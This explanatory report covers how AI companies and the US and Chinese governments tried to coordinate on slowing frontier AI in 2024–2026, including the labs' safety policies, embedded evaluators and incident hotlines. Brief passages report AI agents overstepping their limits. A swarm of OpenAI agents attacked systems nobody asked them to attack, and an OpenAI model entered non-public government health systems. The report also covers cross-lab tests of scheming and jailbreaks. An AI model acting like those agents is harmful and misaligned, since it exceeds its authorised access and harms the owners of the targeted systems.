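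OpenAI used to cite this promise as evidence of its good incentives, for example in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, left the promise out of the company's new principles in April 2026, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In the new document, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". A joint pause is easier to imagine than a company closing its own project to help a competitor. But Altman didn't say what would trigger one, so nobody could show that OpenAI had broken its word. The Charter stayed on OpenAI's website, so it is unclear whether the old promise still holds.

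### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company also promised, with no condition about rivals, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

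This commitment is weaker than it looks, because each company chose its own thresholds and could change its approach as long as it published the reasons. The companies also agreed to publish their safety policies, some of which depend on what rivals do.

### A condition that lowers safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon. If another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it required of itself. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer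 and share information to prove that it was. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause.

OpenAI's reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds. If a terrorist can already get help from a model without safeguards, adding safeguards to another model prevents less harm. The argument is weaker for models that might escape their developers' control, because each such model is a separate danger.

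Suppose we could score safeguards out of 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a rival at 40. If the policy's other conditions were met, OpenAI could drop to 41. A rival with the same policy could not then drop below 40, because the policy would require it to score higher than OpenAI. So two companies that followed this policy and judged each other's safeguards correctly could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other indefinitely.

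They could do so if they misjudged each other. If both are at 80 but each can see only half of the other's safeguards, each will think the other is at 40 and may drop to 41. Each will then think the other is at about 20 and may drop again. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is meant to prevent this mistake, but may be hard to meet when rivals keep their safeguards secret.

### How Anthropic changed its starting point

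Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy had an exception from the start, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces it through later versions. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened it to allow weaker safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

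In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. It separated the measures it would take whatever its rivals did from stricter ones it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that if a careful company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It says of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

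Williams and Freund point out that this changed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell behind. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Two companies following the old rule could both start with strong safeguards and keep them. Under the new rule, each may wait for the other to strengthen its safeguards first, like two tit-for-tat players who start by defecting.

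The July 2026 version contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Would it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
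| Every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those rivals' overall protection | Yes, until it can |
| One rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These promises do not cover a close race in which one rival is careless or secretive, which may be the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations, but does not promise to. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A condition that every rival must meet becomes harder to satisfy as the number of rivals grows, even if all of them are careful. Suppose there are four careful rivals, and Anthropic has an 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each. If those chances are independent, it will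 have strong evidence about all four only 41 per cent of the time.

The rewrite also damaged trust, because it showed rivals that Anthropic can change its policy when a promise becomes hard to keep. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. They worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Still, the new version is more useful to a rival deciding whether to slow down, because it describes more honestly what Anthropic will do.

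A company can also pause work without waiting for its rivals. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing some model work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI could not rule out that its new model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of danger, and its 2025 policy called for a halt at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, so rivals could not be sure what it would do next time.

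### What the companies shared

The main channel for regular sharing was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. For example, a company that discovers a new way to get round its model's safety training can warn the others, whose models may have the same weakness.

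This kind of sharing is a sensible place for rivals to begin, because all of them want to stop criminals from misusing their models. But it is weak evidence of whether a company would slow down, since one determined to win the race would want the warnings too.

OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface that any developer can use. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI's main findings were:

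- The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly ahead of o3.
- They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training.
- They declined to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in tests for invented facts. o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made more things up.
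- o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, or deceptively pursuing a goal.

Anthropic found o3 the most robust of the four OpenAI models it tested. The other three were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Neither company's models seemed seriously misaligned.

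OpenAI warned against sweeping comparisons, because each company knew its own models better and had built its tests around them. The tests were also deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

The exchange was a real but small step in building trust. Each company let its main competitor publish criticism of its products, which could have been embarrassing. But neither showed the other an unreleased model or anything about its training, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out. Testing public models cannot reveal whether a company is secretly training a stronger one. OpenAI called the exchange a pilot, and there seems to have been no second round before autumn 2026.

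### The antitrust problem

Under American antitrust law, a company may decide on its own to delay a model, but it can't always agree with a competitor to do so. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a plain agreement between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations, and usually condemn it without considering the reasons for it. They judge many other kinds of cooperation by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

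Safety is a weak defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that competitors could not defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Two AI companies that agreed to postpone their next models because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

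Public offers can also create antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, which published newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to describe its pricing plans and so invite its main rival to collude. An AI company that offered to delay a release if a named competitor did the same might face a similar accusation. Anthropic's promise to match its rivals' safeguards seems much safer, because it concerns safety practices rather than prices. Sharing warnings or test results also carries less risk, provided the companies do not discuss release dates or prices.

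The companies could avoid much of this uncertainty if Congress passed an exemption or the government required them all to slow down. American law generally allows them to lobby together for such a rule, even if it would limit competition.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026 *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development became automated. It had 1,171 signatures in one early version and more than 1,300 later. The signers feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. They said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

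The statement asked for the ability to slow down later, and many signatories did not want a slowdown yet. This helped it attract senior people, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

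John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement would help create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. This can matter when companies are willing to slow down but doubt each other. In the earlier example, company A needed a two-thirds chance that B would slow down, but put it at only 60 per cent, partly because B might be willing but not trust A. If a public statement raised the chance of that trust from 75 to 90 per cent, the chance that B would slow down would rise to 72 per cent, and A would slow down too.

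However, the endorsements are weak evidence of what either company would do, because signing required little of them. A company that planned to keep racing could still endorse a request for tools that might take years to build. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the statement played down the danger of human extinction.

IFP objected that the statement gave no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" could mean many different policies. IFP proposed thresholds for the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm. Above a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or to new uses of existing AI. IFP also wanted to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage, and recommended that government and industry jointly develop verification technology.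 Schulman hoped the companies would start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government became involved.

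## What happened when AI companies made unilateral concessions in autumn 2026?

The employees' statement of July 2026 asked governments to make a slowdown possible later. On 12 September Amodei called for one to begin and committed Anthropic to a first step without waiting for its rivals or the US government. Over the next eleven weeks Anthropic gave outside evaluators access to its internal systems and postponed training its next model. Its main rivals endorsed the idea within hours of Amodei's call, but there is less evidence that they acted on it.

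### Nine hours in September

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and had been advancing much faster since about that summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

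His plan had three parts. AI companies would host embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first part immediately. The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products.

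Amodei compared Anthropic's evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is a little generous, because Anthropic chose its evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose or dismiss its supervisors.

According to Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei published at 10 a.m. in Washington. About an hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right", which surprised people because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

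Only Altman promised a specific step in return. He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Postponing a share sale could cost a company far more than an endorsement would, though outsiders can't tell how much safety influenced the decision.

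In 1963 Khrushchev answered Kennedy's speech within five days by ordering a halt to bomber production. The AI companies answered Amodei faster, but only with statements. They had reason to agree publicly, regardless of what they planned to do. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced systems illegal. A company that intended to keep racing might well have endorsed a milder plan to avoid a harsher one.

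### A White House promise without penalties

On 29 September Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised to maintain internal safety controls, monitor their own systems, bring in independent auditors or evaluators, and have their boards oversee the work. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the Accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules.

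The Accord got competitors to promise outside scrutiny publicly and at the same time, which Anthropic could not do alone. But the term "auditors or evaluators" is broad. A company could hire a firm to read its documents once a year and say that it had complied, without giving anyone a badge, a laptop or continuing access to its systems. Six companies could therefore all keep the promise and still know very little about one another.

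### What METR could see and publish

Anthropic acted on its promise about a month after making it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), it announced that it had started to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture, and was in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

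METR's six team members worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). By the end of November, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described all three organizations as embedded.

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before on weaker terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on a report that Anthropic had written about itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing. For the assessments that METR published on 5 November, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the removed information.

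With its new access, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason. This was an awkward finding for a company calling for a slowdown. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR would probably have avoided both findings if it were simply helping with publicity.

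The public could not see most of the evidence behind the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could speed up other AI developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

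Anthropic's reason is believable, because if the evidence showed rivals how to automate their research, publishing it would speed up the race that Amodei wanted to slow. However, a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have made the same cuts. So OpenAI or Google would have to take METR's word for what was happening inside Anthropic, much as Egypt and Israel relied on American monitors in Sinai. That arrangement worked partly because the Americans watched both armies. METR would be more useful to Anthropic's rivals if it had the same access to them, since it could then compare the companies without revealing their secrets to each other.

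Embedded evaluators also depend on what staff tell them. An employee who thinks a frank answer could end their career will say less, even if the evaluator has full access to the computers. The inspectors who checked American and Soviet missiles had detailed rules about what they could measure, photograph and ask to see. AI companies could similarly write down in advance what their staff may tell an evaluator, and promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

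Altman had promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, but it is unclear whether OpenAI, Google, Meta or SpaceXAI had done so on terms like Anthropic's by early December.

### The steps of November

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a way to pace the frontier. Amodei also listed things that Anthropic was already doing without a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that he called them experiments, not permanent commitments. They included these steps:

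- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests.
- It limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.
- It postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training, from November until at least January.
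- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security teams could still use it.
- It had moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

The delay in pretraining is the clearest sacrifice on the list. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no security incident had forced the decision. The pause in releases is harder to call a concession, because Anthropic had found its classifiers inadequate, and even a company with no interest in slowing down might hold back a product it thought criminals could misuse.

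Amodei argued that six weeks is a lot of time when American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it could lose half of it. However, the delay looks smaller next to METR's estimate. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of the year and worked at twice its former speed for the other 46, it would still achieve what used to take 92 weeks. The actual delay affects only the pretraining of one model, so the company would lose even less. Anthropic has given up some speed relative to its rivals, but it is almost certainly still moving faster than it was a year ago.

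The 14-day wait is smaller still. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how inadequate it seemed. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that Anthropic's model Claude would go through six more generations between the start of runaway self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits would add at most 12 weeks, and could add less because researchers could work with the previous model during each wait.

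Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction. But his group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and it wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and says Anthropic would stop only if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. These critics are judging whether the steps would make AI safe. A small step that didn't make AI safe could still help build trust, as long as rivals could learn something from it about Anthropic's intentions.

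Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on the day of the news, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence that investors saw no loss in the delay, especially for a new share that had dipped below its $83 offer price the week before. Investors may also have liked the prospect of regulation, or of fewer accidents. But a rival looking for a costly signal could reasonably ask what Anthropic had given up, given that its share price rose.

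### How far the steps followed Osgood's rules

Osgood wanted each step to be announced in advance, easy to check and part of a series that continued whether or not the rival responded. The requirement that the first steps involve a large sacrifice comes not from Osgood but from later work by Kydd and Bowen on why rivals believe a signal. The table applies these ideas to Anthropic's three main concessions.

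| | Embedded evaluators | Delay in pretraining | 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced before it began? | Yes | No, it was already under way | Yes |
| Main cost | Embarrassing findings, possible leaks | At least six weeks on one model | Up to two weeks per model |
| Can a rival check it? | Yes, from what METR publishes | Only through the evaluators | Only through the evaluators, and with difficulty |
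| Matched by early December? | OpenAI promised to; delivery unclear | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

Verification is the weakest part of Anthropic's commitment. A rival can see that Anthropic has not released a model, but not whether it has begun to train one. The evaluators could presumably confirm the delay from the company's computing records. But when Anthropic explained in October why it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, it gave information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material. That is the same information that would show whether it had kept its word. Anthropic could easily solve this by letting METR publish one sentence saying whether pretraining had begun by a given date, which would reveal nothing about how the model works.

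Even evaluators inside the company would find the 14-day wait hard to verify. They would have to decide whether a model advances the frontier and whether a project is meant to improve future models or to make them safer. Many projects could do both. For example, a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning might make the next model more honest and also better at mathematics. A sceptical rival could therefore see many violations by a company that was obeying the rule in good faith.

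Anthropic's concessions grew from admitting evaluators, which need not slow its research, to delaying a model. Osgood advised taking larger risks only as the rival reciprocated. Anthropic went further even though by late November it had received only endorsements, one specific promise from OpenAI, and the Accord. This resembles the persistence that can break a deadlock between two suspicious players, though it leaves the persistent player worse off if the others are exploiters. Anthropic limited its potential losses by calling the steps experiments, which let it drop them quickly but also gave rivals a reason not to rely on them.

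Osgood also wanted the first mover to invite a response without demanding one. Amodei instead called on governments to require the other companies to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. This is closer to enforcement than to reassurance, which makes sense if Amodei doubts that goodwill would be enough.

Amodei has another theory of how rivals come to follow, which he calls the "race to the top". When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. This could well spread embedded evaluators, since a safety researcher may prefer an employer that has them. It seems less likely to spread delays. Recruits might admire a slower company, but its competitors would gain customers and time while it waited, and Amodei concedes that the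 method works best for the company in the lead.

OpenAI responded to the second essay by echoing its calls for guardrails, according to the headline on *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026), by Lotz. The response was another statement, although a few days would have been too little time to arrange much else.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Late on 12 September David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, it would show that their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, for example to keep out competitors.

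Altman in effect accepted the challenge when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had complained in his first essay that Anthropic was accused of regulatory capture for supporting regulation. In his second, he presented the company's voluntary steps as proof that it believed in the rules it was proposing. Anthropic had at least partly passed Sacks's own test by the end of November. OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators would also count if the company has kept it.

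But the voluntary steps are much smaller than the ones Amodei wants the law to require. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic's 14 days is less than a quarter of the shorter period. A willing company in an assurance game would behave this way, doing a little alone and much more once its rivals had to do the same. A company seeking regulatory capture might also do just enough to make its proposals look sincere.

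The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small newcomers, the usual victims of regulatory capture. The waiting period would fall most heavily on the company that advances the frontier, which is often the leader. But licensed testers could stop a company from training or releasing a model, and a rich company with a large safety staff might satisfy them more easily. The rules would probably burden Anthropic, though less than some of its close competitors.

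Karpf accepts that a commercial race encourages companies to take risks, and for that reason he doesn't think the industry should police itself or that Amodei should have so much say over its pace. This objection applies most directly to the White House Accord, which left the companies in charge of their own compliance. It applies less to the November proposals, which call for mandatory testing by government agencies or organizations they license. It also applies to the pretraining delay, because Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if the company is not satisfied with its own progress on safety by January.

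## Could the United States and China build up to a verified AI agreement?

The law that Amodei proposed in November would bind only companies subject to American law. A limit that also covered Chinese companies would need an agreement between the two governments, which have been talking about AI since 2024. So far they have agreed to keep talking, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep people in charge of major military decisions. None of these commitments limits how capable their AI systems may become.

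### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Beijing in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalize it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

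The dialogue began in September as part of the trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides first discussed AI under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side, and He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for the economy, led the Chinese side. Holding the dialogue within the trade talks put AI on an agenda that both leaders cared about, but it also tied the dialogue to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

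At their Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The next round was due in November, but it is unclear whether it took place. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not announced a date. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as due that month. Neither government seems to have announced a separate round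 since. The summit may have taken its place, but Trump and Xi met for only an hour and also had to discuss trade, Iran and Taiwan.

Bessent named one result, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI must always remain under human control, but does not mention a military pledge. Neither side has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It could matter a good deal if it slowed weapons that gain an advantage by acting faster than people can. But a government could call almost any drone attack "minor", or count an officer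 who approves a hundred targets a minute as human involvement.

| Step | Does it limit capability? | What does it cost? | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | No | Officials' time | There is nothing to check |
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | No, it limits one use | Little, unless a side wanted to hand the decision to AI | No |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | No | Officials' time | Only whether meetings take place |
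| Incident channel, September 2026 | No | An embarrassing admission each time a side uses it | Partly, if the incident reaches the other country |
| Military AI pledge, November 2026 | No, it limits some uses | Possibly slower military decisions | Neither side has announced a method |

Almost all of these steps require little sacrifice, so they are weak evidence of either side's intentions. They could still be useful if they lead to more demanding steps, as the invitations to observe military exercises in the 1970s eventually led to inspections.

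### What counts as an incident?

Bessent has said that either government should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* found no public information on who would staff the warning channel, what would trigger an alert or how the recipient should respond.

Chinese commentators noticed these gaps early. People involved in the Chinese side of the talks told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists the main ones: which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, how soon a government must report it, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to report. The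 last item goes further than anything Bessent has described in public, since it would make reporting through a hotline obligatory.

The two governments use different names for the technology. The White House calls the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout, as a comparison in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. The difference may be harmless, because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. But unclear terms have caused misunderstandings before. In 1991 Washington and Moscow both promised "central storage" for warheads and later found out that they meant different places.

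A near miss in the spring of 2026 shows why the definition of an incident matters. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, retells a CNN report about American military analysts who used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the analysts' report and saw that it was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. The mistake could have started a fight between two nuclear powers, but it might not count as an incident because no model had escaped anyone's control. Reporting it would also have required the United States to admit that it had nearly boarded a Chinese ship by mistake.

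Wang thinks the main dispute is over who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report. Each government could stay silent about awkward incidents if the decision were its own, but letting the other side demand an explanation may give it a way to learn about secret systems.

Even a prompt warning may not be convincing. Suppose China finds an American AI agent in a power company's computers and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the US government sent it. The US government calls to say that it was an accident. It would say the same after a deliberate attack, so the call alone should leave China's estimate at 30 per cent. But suppose the US government also hands over the agent's activity records and a way to shut it down. If it would do this 80 per cent of the time after an accident but only 10 per cent of the time after a deliberate attack, China's estimate should fall to about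 5 per cent. The two governments could therefore make the channel much more useful by agreeing in advance what a warning must contain.

Each side can also partly check whether the other is reporting honestly, because an agent that enters foreign computers leaves traces there. For example, OpenAI disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. A government that found such traces without having been warned would know that the other side had missed the incident or hidden it. But a model that escaped control inside a company's own data centre might leave no evidence abroad.

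Someone also has to answer the channel. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the new channel requires the two countries only to recognize that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other first. He recommended named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures. These seem a sensible place to start, and the two sides could test all three with a practice alert.

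### Competing ideas about what comes next

Specialists at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, want regular technical exchanges, without bargaining, before any talk of red lines. One of them, Kyle Chan, suggested starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, according to EconoTimes. This carries little risk and would help the two governments agree on how to run a safety test, which they must do before they can agree to ban models that fail it. Seismologists similarly had to learn how Soviet rock carried vibrations before anyone could settle the dispute over Soviet explosions. But experts could exchange papers for years while both countries kept racing. Without bargaining, neither government would learn whether the other would accept a limit.

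Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin commentary, wants to move sooner to requirements that developers must meet before they release a powerful system, because an alert helps only after something has gone wrong. He sees an obstacle in American policy. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The voluntary White House Accord leaves testing largely to the companies, so the US government would have trouble promising China that they will all test properly.

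Amodei has proposed increasingly demanding levels of agreement. The first would ban narrow, dangerous uses of AI. A later one would require testing before release, and the most ambitious would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Both governments could accept the first level fairly easily, because it mostly rules out actions that would endanger them too. The order resembles Osgood's advice to begin with small risks, but it also leaves the hardest question until last, as the North Korean deals did. If AI is already speeding up its own development, the limit on self-improvement may be the most urgent part.

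The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would start with strict limits instead of building up to them. Its draft treaty, published in 2025, calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. The cap would be well below the amount of computing already used to train leading models. The institute assumes that members will not trust each other, so its treaty includes verification from the start. The coalition would also try to stop countries outside it from continuing the race, because a ban that covered only members would give an advantage to countries that stayed out.

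This design avoids a long series of easy steps that never reaches a real limit, and it would leave less time for a breakout. But it is close to a single large exchange, the kind of deal rivals find hardest to make. The United States would have to give up its fastest-growing industry's main product, and both governments would have to open their most secret data centres, before either had seen the other keep a smaller promise. The institute acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. A serious accident might create it quickly, so having a draft ready is useful even for governments that now prefer to start small.

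The proposals can be combined. The two countries could start technical exchanges and a working alert channel immediately, while a smaller group prepared the verified limit. Negotiators would need to set a date for moving from these first steps to the limit, or the first steps could end up replacing it.

### Who should be at the table?

China's foreign ministry welcomes the dialogue with Washington, but its spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI. He was answering a reporter who suggested that the new arrangement reflected American ideas more than Chinese ones, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Chinese officials might hope that a wider forum would give them more allies against American technology controls. However, a verified limit among nearly 200 countries would take far longer to negotiate than one between the two that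 build the most capable models.

Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that federal action could be slow and that California could try cooperating with China first. The state could usefully share safety rules or test methods, since many of the leading AI companies are based there. But it could not promise anything about American military AI or export controls.

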